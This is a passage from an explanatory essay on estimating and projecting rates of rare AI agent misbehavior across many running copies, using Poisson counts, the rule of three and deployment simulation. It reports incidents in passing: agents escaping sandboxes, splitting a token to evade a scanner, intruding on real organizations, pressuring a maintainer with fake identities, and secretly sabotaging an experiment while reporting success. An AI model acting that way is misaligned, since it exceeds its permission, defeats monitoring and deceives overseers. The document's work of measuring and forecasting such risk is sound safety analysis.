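# How rare misbehavior by an AI model adds up across many copies

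## One model, many running copies

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once. The same model may answer a student's question, repair an engineer's program and sort a law firm's mail at the same time, in sessions that have no contact with one another. If the model does something harmful in a very small share of its sessions, the total harm depends on that share, the number of sessions, and whether the harmful sessions are scattered over time or happen together. Insurers and security staff have long made such estimates for people, who also steal, lie and break rules at some low rate. Copies of a model resemble a workforce in some ways, but the differences change some of the calculations.

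Testers can easily miss a low rate of misbehavior. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing, while a company that runs a million sessions a day should expect about ten incidents daily. Deployments have grown large enough for this to matter. One US military AI platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

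### Weights, instances and inputs

Most current AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in training, algorithms run the network on many examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. The finished weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one session to the next. If a developer later trains the model further and releases an update, the update has different weights and may behave differently.

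An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of a model. All instances of a model share the same weights, but each has its own input, or context: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents or web pages the session has brought in, and whatever the model has already written. A server usually processes requests from many users in one batch, so a single set of weights in memory can serve many instances at a time.

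A model is only one part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser, a file system or a memory so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Two instances of one model can therefore work inside different products, with different instructions and permissions. One may only be able to write text to a customer, while another may have access to a company's servers.

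Instances normally have no information about one another. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a blog post about the AI company Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, notes that instances have separate contexts and no common memory, and that many exist only for one short subtask, without information about the larger job. A human employee, by contrast, carries years of experience from one task to the next. Developers can weaken this separation between instances by giving several agents access to the same files or letting one agent delegate work to others, so that text one instance wrote becomes part of another's input.

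### Why the same input can lead to different actions

Two instances of a model can behave differently because they receive different inputs, but they can also behave differently on the same input. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses its weights and the input to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the procedure. Once two instances have drawn different tokens, their inputs differ, and their outputs can diverge further with each step.

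Developers can reduce this randomness through a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same each time, but in practice it often is not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, Horace He describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

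The cause was in the server. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling in the same batch. When two tokens were almost equally probable, the small difference was enough to change which one the model chose. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also measured how outputs diverge with hardware, software and numerical precision.

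When He rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out the same, though his test server took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26. A developer can therefore remove the randomness by accepting slower output, but this would not eliminate rare misbehavior. A model that always gives the same output for the same input would misbehave every time on some inputs and never on the rest, so the frequency of incidents would depend entirely on which inputs people supplied.

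An agent's behavior also varies because the world it acts on changes. A website may respond once and fail the next time, and a file may have a new owner. OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying tasks in which one of its agents had gone wrong. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it noted that the agent might not take the same action again, because of randomness and because the environment was imperfectly reconstructed. An investigator who repeats a bad session and sees it go well has therefore learned little, since the bad action may have had a one-in-a-hundred chance on that same input.

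### Episodes, exposure and rates

Counting incidents requires a unit of activity. An *episode* is one task or session that one instance carries out, from its first input to its end. *Exposure* is the amount of activity over which misbehavior could occur, counted in episodes or agent-hours. An agent-hour is one instance working for one hour. The *rate*, written *p*, is the probability of a stated misbehavior per unit of exposure, so it can be interpreted only when both the unit and the behavior are specified.

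The unit matters because episodes vary widely in length. A chat may last a few seconds, while OpenAI describes agents whose work can unfold over days or weeks. A longer run offers more occasions for an unwanted action, and it may also be riskier per hour. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that a model built for persistence often kept looking for a way around a restriction where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI published no rates for these tendencies, so outsiders can't tell how steeply the risk rises with time. A count of agent-hours treats every hour of a session as equally risky, though later hours may be riskier than the first.

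Rates of misbehavior are also hard to compare when they use different units. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports misbehavior in ChatGPT per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is a single reply. In a sample of traffic from March 2026, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in about 207 of every 100,000 turns. If every conversation had ten turns, that rate would be consistent with anywhere from 207 to 2,070 affected conversations per 100,000. The number would be 207 if the false replies always filled whole conversations, and 2,070 if no conversation contained more than one.

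A rate describes a model in a particular stream of work. The model's *disposition* is what it tends to do in each kind of situation, as fixed by its weights. If a share *w* of episodes presents a certain kind of situation, and the model misbehaves with probability *q* in situations of that kind, the overall rate is the sum of the products over all the kinds:

*p* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + …

One model might misbehave only when it lacks a permission it needs to finish the job, and get around the restriction in one such case out of ten. In a workplace where a needed permission is missing in one episode out of 1,000, its rate of misbehavior is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 episodes. Another model might have a one in 10,000 chance of misbehaving in every episode, whatever the circumstances, so the two models have the same rate in that workplace. At a firm with stricter controls, where a needed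 permission is missing in half of all episodes, the first model's rate rises to one in 20 while the second's stays the same, even though neither model's weights have changed.

For the same reason, a test result does not translate directly into a rate in use. Testers looking for rare behavior choose situations likely to bring it out, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently once deployed than it does in such adversarial settings. The test gives evidence about *q* for one kind of situation, but the rate in use also depends on *w*, how often that situation comes up.

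### What counts as misbehavior

*Misbehavior* means a harmful action that an agent takes unasked. An agent may go beyond what its user or operator has authorized. It may deceive its user, for instance by claiming to have finished work it has not done. Or it may enter outsiders' computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Many cases are less dramatic. During a trial inside OpenAI, a model told to post its results only to the company's Slack published them on a public code-sharing site. In tests, researchers have also seen models sabotage tasks, attempt blackmail and try to copy their own weights to another machine.

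Misbehavior is different from ordinary error. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment, in which a system's goals or actions depart from what people intended. It argues that where there is no adversary, standard engineering practice such as testing can greatly reduce the harm from mistakes, as it does with human ones. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because two folders have similar names has made an error, while an agent that deletes a log to hide what it did from its user has misbehaved.

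The line is often hard to draw from the outside, since a false statement looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning contradicts it. Williams and colleagues use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They count a reply as "fabricated facts" only if the chain of thought indicates that the information is not true. This gives graders a usable rule, but a falsehood counts as ordinary error whenever the written reasoning doesn't address whether it is true. Their list of misaligned actions also includes behavior that does little harm, such as asking the user for needless confirmation, which would not be misbehavior in the sense given above.

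Misuse begins with a person's request. If a user asks for help with a fraud and the model complies, the harm is real, but the model has done what the user wanted. Williams and colleagues put most such cases in a separate class, disallowed content. The distinction affects counting because the amount of misuse depends on how many ill-intentioned people try and how long they persist, whereas an agent can misbehave while working for an honest user.

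Official American definitions of insider risk, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, cover harm that an employee does "wittingly or unwittingly", so they include carelessness as well as deliberate harm. Anyone who compares a rate for human insiders with a rate for AI agents has to check that both include errors or that both leave them out.

### Two firms with 10,000 workers each

One hypothetical firm employs 10,000 people, and another runs 10,000 instances of one model. Each person or instance completes one task a day, and in both firms an average of one task in 10,000 involves misbehavior.

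The expected number of incidents is one a day at both firms. It is the sum of the chances for each task, 10,000 × 1/10,000, whether or not the workers act independently. A manager who needed only the long-run average could treat the two firms alike.

But the averages arise differently. The employees differ in temperament, debts, grievances and what they think they can get away with, so most may never do anything wrong and a few may cause nearly all the trouble. The instances have identical weights, so any differences between them come from their inputs, the state of the world they act on, and chance.

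A rate of one in 10,000 doesn't show whether incidents will be spread out or clustered. One incident a day for 100 days gives the same average over that period as 100 incidents on a single day. A firm can plan for a steady trickle, but 100 incidents in one morning may overwhelm the staff who investigate them, or do damage that a later quiet period can't undo. The manager would want to know which pattern each firm should prepare for.

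When a bookkeeper diverts a payment, the employer learns a good deal about that bookkeeper and perhaps something about the firm's controls, but little about the honesty of the other bookkeepers. If one of 10,000 instances of an AI model diverts a payment, the other 9,999 have the same weights. But they have different inputs, and because outputs are sampled randomly, they might act differently even with the same input, so it is unclear how much the manager's opinion of them should change.

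The remedies may differ too. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, and they recommend similar measures: testing before access, continuous monitoring, and clear grounds for withdrawing access. They focus on the harm an insider can do with its access and do not address what happens when thousands of insiders have the same weights. An employer can dismiss a dishonest bookkeeper and keep everyone else, but ending a misbehaving instance's session achieves little, because the session would soon have ended anyway and the next one starts from the same weights. The manager could withdraw the model and lose 10,000 workers over one incident, or ask the developer to change the weights, which would alter the behavior of every copy, for better or worse.

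## Adding up independent episodes and agent-hours

The manager of 10,000 instances needs to know how many incidents to expect and how unevenly they will fall across the days. The simplest calculation assumes that every episode has the same small chance *p* of misbehavior and that episodes are *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Instances of one model are not fully independent, but some of the results hold anyway, and the others give a baseline for judging how much dependence matters.

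### The expected number of incidents

Each episode scores 1 if the instance misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, so its average score over many repetitions is *p*, the chance of misbehavior. The number of incidents in *N* episodes is the sum of their scores. The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, so the expected number of incidents is *pN*. If the chances differ from one episode to the next, the expected number is their total, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ.

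The expected number of incidents doesn't depend on whether episodes are independent. Suppose misbehavior comes only from a fault in shared software, which makes all 10,000 instances misbehave on one day in 10,000. Each episode still has a one in 10,000 chance of misbehavior, and the expected number is still one incident a day. But the firm would typically go 27 years without an incident and then have 10,000 at once.

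### The chance of at least one

An episode that goes wrong with chance *p* goes well with chance 1 − *p*. If the episodes are independent, their chances multiply, so all *N* of them go well with chance (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one incident is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*pN*)

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The approximation works because 1 − *p* is very close to *e*^(−*p*) when *p* is small. For 10,000 episodes with *p* equal to one in 10,000, the exact formula gives 63.214% and the approximation gives 63.212%.

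The approximate formula depends only on the product *pN*, so a million episodes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an incident, also have a 63% chance of at least one. When *pN* is small, the chance of at least one incident is nearly equal to *pN*. For example, it is just under 1% when *pN* is 0.01. It reaches 95% when *pN* is 3 and exceeds 99.99% when *pN* is 10.

Without independence, the chance of at least one incident can be anywhere from *p* to *pN*, or up to 100% if *pN* is 1 or more. It is as low as *p* when all the instances go wrong together, as with the shared fault, which occurs on one day in 10,000. It reaches *pN* if the incidents never coincide, so when *pN* is 1, exactly one instance goes wrong every day.

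### The spread of the counts

Independence also determines how much the count varies from day to day. When *N* is large and *p* is small, the number of incidents follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If *m* is the expected number, *pN*, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is

*e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, and 0! is 1. With one expected incident a day, about 37% of days bring none, 37% bring one, 18% bring two and 6% bring three. Fewer than 2% of days bring four or more. Ten or more would come on about one day in nine million, or once in 25,000 years. If the manager ever sees 100 incidents in a morning, bad luck is not a credible explanation, and the instances were almost certainly not failing independently at the assumed rate.

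The standard deviation of a Poisson count, the usual measure of its spread, is the square root of *m*. A deployment that expects 100 incidents a day will have between about 80 and 120 on about 95% of days. One that expects 10,000 will usually stay within 2% of that number. A large deployment of independent workers therefore has many incidents, but their daily number is predictable.

The Poisson formula remains close when the chance of misbehavior varies between episodes, as long as each chance is small and the episodes are independent. It is fairly accurate even for the model described earlier that misbehaves in one out of ten cases where it lacks a permission. If the model lacks a permission in exactly ten of the day's 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, while the formula gives 63%.

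### From episodes to agent-hours

The same reasoning works for agent-hours. The *hazard*, *h*, is the rate of misbehavior per agent-hour at a given moment. If *h* is constant, we can divide an instance's *T* hours of work into *n* short slices, each with a chance *hT*/*n* of an incident. The chance of no incident in any slice is (1 − *hT*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches *e*^(−*hT*) as the slices get shorter. If *M* independent instances each work for *T* hours, the chance that none of them misbehaves is *e*^(−*hMT*).

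The total number of agent-hours is *MT*, so the expected number of incidents is *hMT* and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*hMT*). If *hL* is small, the chance *p* of an incident in a single episode of *L* hours is about *hL*, so an incident is about 60 times as likely in a ten-hour session as in a ten-minute one.

Aviation engineers also state their targets per hour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a goal of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

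The time a task would take a person is not a measure of how long an AI model runs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In a passage that Ftrain reposted, Anthropic noted that such figures measure task difficulty. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

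### Thirty thousand agents for a day

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures about its internal agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000.

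If 30,000 agents are running at all times, they work 30,000 × 24 = 720,000 agent-hours a day. No single agent has to run all day, since a new session can begin as another ends. The hazard is unknown, so the figures below use several assumed values.

| Supposed hazard per agent-hour | Expected incidents per day | Chance of at least one per day | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 7.2 | 99.9% | 2,628 |
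| One in a million | 0.72 | 51% | 263 |
| One in 10 million | 0.072 | 6.9% | 26 |
| One in a billion | 0.00072 | 0.07% | 0.26 |

At one in a million per hour, a single agent running around the clock would average one incident every 114 years. The platform would have at least one incident on about half of all days, and would go a week without one only about once in 150 weeks. Even at the aviation rate of one in a billion per hour, the platform would average one incident every four years.

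The expected 0.72 incidents a day doesn't depend on the agents being independent, but the 51% chance of at least one incident does. If incidents always came in independent batches of ten, there would be an average of 0.072 batches a day, and the chance of any incident on a given day would drop to about 7%.

Anthropic's figures also show how much a rate depends on its unit. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that an automated monitor, which checks the agents' actions before they take effect, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. That is only 0.002%, but it means at least 21,000 blocked decisions, or nearly 700 a day. If all of those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, which worked about 22 million agent-hours that month, the monitor blocked roughly one decision per 1,000 agent-hours.

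This is almost 1,000 times the assumed hazard of one in a million, but the two figures measure different things. The monitor may have blocked some harmless actions and missed some harmful ones. A single agent may also have tried the same forbidden step many times. Estimating the true rate of misbehavior from such records is a separate problem.

### When longer sessions differ from more sessions

If the hazard is constant, the expected number of incidents depends only on the total number of agent-hours. Thirty thousand agents working for one hour carry the same risk as one agent working for 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years. Replacing a few long sessions with many short ones that add up to the same number of hours would not change that number.

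Evidence from long-running agents suggests that the hazard is not constant. Before OpenAI's model could publish its results on a public site against instructions, it had to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI reported that the model took an hour to find a vulnerability. If such a search always takes an hour, a thousand half-hour sessions would produce no breaches of this kind, while 500 one-hour sessions, the same total time, might produce several.

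Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the time *t* since the session began, so that it equals *at*, where *a* is a constant. The expected number of incidents in a session of *L* hours is then *aL*²/2. A deployment of *E* agent-hours contains *E*/*L* such sessions, so its expected number of incidents is *aLE*/2. Doubling the length of every session therefore doubles the expected number of incidents, even if the total number of agent-hours stays the same. If a day's 720,000 agent-hours produced 0.72 incidents in one-hour sessions, they would produce about 5.8 in eight-hour sessions and 17 in 24-hour sessions.

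Shorter sessions are not always safer. If most misbehavior came from agents misreading their instructions at the start, each new session would add to the risk, and many short sessions would cause more incidents than a few long ones.

The hazard may also depend on what happens during the session. In another case OpenAI described, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled the token while the program was running. The obstacle seems to have raised the risk, regardless of how long the session had run, and an agent's own earlier errors may raise it too.

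The average hazard then depends on how often obstacles arise, as it did for the model that lacked permissions. Splitting the work into shorter sessions would not help much here, because the next session on the same job would run into the same obstacle.

### Counting actions and counting runs

The *Incident Report* (August 2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

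The 122 runs contained 19 actions, or 0.156 per run, but only 10 runs (8.2%) contained any. If the actions had occurred independently at 0.156 per run, each run would have had a 14.4% chance of containing at least one, and 17 or 18 runs would have had any, rather than 10, so the actions were clustered.

The choice of unit affects forecasts. Someone planning ten more runs under the same conditions, with the same mix of models, would get a 79% chance of at least one affected run by putting the action rate into the Poisson formula. Using the share of runs affected gives 57%.

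Some of the clustering comes from combining different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. But the actions were clustered even within Mythos 5's runs. If its 17 actions had been independent, they would have fallen in about 14 of the 43 runs, but they fell in nine. The chance of independent actions falling in nine or fewer runs is about one in 3,000.

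AISI attributes the cases mainly to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. A reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), summarizes AISI's technical report and gives a count of seven actions in the most serious run. If that count is right, the remaining ten Mythos 5 actions fell in eight of the other 42 runs. If those ten had been independent, they would have fallen in about nine runs, so there is little sign of clustering outside the most serious run. In that run, many of the actions were steps in the same plan, in which the agent researched the maintainers, set up false accounts, submitted the code and then wrote to people to get it accepted.

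The runs also differed. In some, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive methods, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The runs were not entirely separate either, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

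AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out what the models could do. The 8.2% therefore applies to that test and a particular selection of models. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

### Frequency and severity

A count of incidents gives a needless restart the same weight as a stolen database. Rabanser and colleagues note that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences, and may prefer a part that often fails harmlessly to one that fails rarely but catastrophically. The same distinction applies to financial losses. If 99 incidents cost $100 each and one costs $1 million, the average loss is about $10,100, and nearly all of it comes from the $1 million incident.

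The formulas above also apply to severe incidents alone. Suppose the 30,000 agents have a hazard of one in a million per hour and one incident in 100 is severe, independently of the rest. The platform would expect 0.0072 severe incidents a day, or about one every 139 days. The chance of at least one over a full year would be 93%, though a manager might conclude after three months without one that severe incidents don't happen.

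Most of the events that companies record appear to be minor. Anthropic uses one monitor to block actions and a second to review transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that the second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those go on to human staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per 1,000. Many of these flags may be false alarms, so they give only a rough idea of how many incidents are minor. OpenAI replayed tasks in which its model had misbehaved, and rated every case that its new safeguards missed as low severity.

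Severe cases are not always rare, however. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a LessWrong post about 8,600 real coding sessions, reports severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success in around 2% of sessions each. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorization, and some falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. At 2% a session, a team has an even chance of at least one severe case of a given kind after about 35 independent sessions. These incidents are far from catastrophic, and their rate is hard to interpret without knowing how "severe" was defined.

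A severity rating also depends on whether it describes what an agent tried to do or what happened. In one case that OpenAI rated low-severity, a model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions it reported, partly because a human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and it described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. A low count of harmful outcomes may therefore reflect the strength of the defenses more than the behavior of the agents. If reviewers catch 99% of malicious changes, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through.

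## Estimating a low rate and projecting it to a larger deployment

The expected number of incidents is the rate of misbehavior multiplied by the size of the deployment. Developers want this number before they release a model, so they have to estimate the rate from tests, which are usually far smaller than the deployment.

### Counting incidents in a test

The simplest method is to run the model *n* times, count the incidents and divide by *n*. If a tester sees 20 incidents in 100,000 independent runs, the estimate is one in 5,000, and the usual error is about the square root of the count, or 4.5 incidents either way. The method fails when the tester sees no incidents, because it gives a rate of zero, which few people would believe of a complicated system.

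A standard shortcut, the *rule of three*, gives an upper limit in that case. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is about *e*^(−*pn*), as in the previous section. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is 2.996, or roughly 3. A tester who sees no incident in *n* runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time.

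After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misbehavior is about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. A few thousand runs can't reliably distinguish a rate of one in a million from a much higher one. The chance that 3,000 runs all come out clean is 99.7% if the true rate is one in a million, and still 74% if the rate is 100 times higher, at one in 10,000.

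Testers can also use the rule to plan a test. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, used about 100,000 samples, so a behavior with a true rate of three in 100,000 had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. But a single sighting gives only a rough estimate of the rate, since one incident in 100,000 runs is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate from about one in four million to one in 18,000.

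Real incident counts are often this small. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. A run, as Fortune (2026) explains, is a single session in which the model gets a task inside a controlled environment. The review turned up three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. That is one incident per 47,002 runs. (The resemblance to the one in 47,000 *decisions* that Anthropic's monitor blocked in August is a coincidence.)

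The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organization. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the estimated rate to one in 23,501. Even if the three incidents were independent, the 95% range for the incident rate would be about one in 228,000 runs to one in 16,000.

The 141,006 runs in the denominator are also a doubtful guide to other settings. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, and in a properly isolated one the model could not have reached a real organization even if it had tried. Every such run lowers the rate without showing anything about the model's restraint. The tasks were hacking exercises, so the rate can't be applied to a chatbot or a coding assistant.

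### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with an existing product has a better source of test inputs in its past user conversations. Williams and colleagues use these in a method they call deployment simulation.

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on their list of misbehaviors. For each listed kind, the researchers choose fixed grading instructions, and a separate model checks every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. Once the new model is in use, the same graders check a sample of its real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

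Because the messages come from ordinary traffic, each kind of situation appears in the sample about as often as it does in use, unlike in hand-written tests.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior actually occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would put it at 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough for many decisions about whether to release a model.

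Some forecasts were much worse, and OpenAI estimates that errors in the tail are roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulated rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Over a million replies, that is 352 cases instead of the predicted 17.

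To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any gap between those results and the real record must come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

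A simpler forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation came closer than this in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance, because GPT-5.4 resembled its predecessor in many respects. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in eight. So it is mainly useful for spotting behavior that is about to become more or less common. This evidence is not a pure test of prediction, because the researchers improved the simulation and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone had looked at the outcomes.

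OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a million messages a day, a behavior just below that rate would still occur almost five times daily. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one.

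The lowest rate that a sample can rule out is higher for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect a new kind if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, 700,000 conversations were enough to rule out any with a rate above about one in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit of one in 233,000 for the same sample, but only if the audit could reliably detect a new kind from a single case.

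Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because what an agent does next depends on files, websites and other programs. Researchers can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems to see whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, and had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

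The researchers then showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With it, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehavior rates were roughly within the error margins of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The replay shows that the simulated tools were realistic for a model whose record the researchers already had, but forecasting a new agent's behavior is harder.

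### The same average from different inputs

Replaying traffic gives an average rate over many inputs, but two models with the same average can be very different to test and to use.

Suppose model A has a one in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on every input. Model B misbehaves half the time on one input in 5,000, and never on the rest. Both have an average rate of one in 10,000. The table shows how the chance of seeing at least one incident depends on how a tester divides the runs among inputs.

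| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different inputs, one run each | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 different inputs, one run each | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 different inputs, 1,000 runs each | over 99.9% | 2% |

The last two tests use the same number of runs, but the last will almost certainly miss model B's fault, because its 100 inputs probably don't include a bad one. The tester might apply the rule of three to 100,000 clean runs and report a rate below three in 100,000, when the true rate is ten in 100,000. The test shows only that fewer than about 3% of inputs trigger the fault.

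The difference also matters in deployment. If a firm gives each model 10,000 fresh inputs a day, both will average one incident a day with the same spread. If the firm instead runs one input 10,000 times, perhaps as a scheduled job in thousands of branches, model A will still average one incident. Model B will most likely cause none, but there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the input is a bad one, in which case about 5,000 runs will go wrong. However, model B is easier to repair once someone has found the bad inputs, because the firm can block them without affecting other work.

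Some misbehavior is concentrated in particular situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a fictional AI laboratory where the staff had decided to go ahead with a training experiment despite the agent's objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had completed successfully. Twenty runs are enough to show that the rate in this scenario is very high, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 99%. But 20 runs without interference would be far too few to show that another model is safe in the same scenario, because by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as about 15%.

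The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rate of 19 in 20 does not predict how often Gemini's ordinary users would see them. Nobody knows how often a situation like this arises, but if it arose in one session in a million, it would add about one incident per million sessions.

Concentration can also reduce the number of test sessions needed, if the tester knows where the risk lies. Suppose agents lack a permission they need in one session out of 1,000, and a tester runs 3,000 such sessions without an incident. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one incident per 1,000 of those sessions, so they can add at most about one incident per million sessions overall. A tester drawing sessions at random would need about three million to establish the same limit. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work, in which researchers would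 sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. The smaller number of tests is enough only for the situations the tester picked, and the rest of the traffic needs its own limit.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

A test run with no misbehavior looks the same whether the model had a one in 100 chance of misbehaving or no chance at all. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of the missing information by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. Researchers can estimate this by repeating the query many times. If the behavior is a particular sentence, they can instead calculate its probability from the model's probabilities for each token.

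Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk usually comes from a few at the top. *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. *Q*(100) is therefore the cutoff for the riskiest 1% of queries, and the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 should have an elicitation probability near *Q*(100,000). A test with 1,000 queries is too small to measure *Q*(100,000) directly, so the researchers estimate it by extending the trend among the test's riskiest queries.

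They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then for many distributions ln *S*(*ψ*) is close to a straight line at the top end:

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

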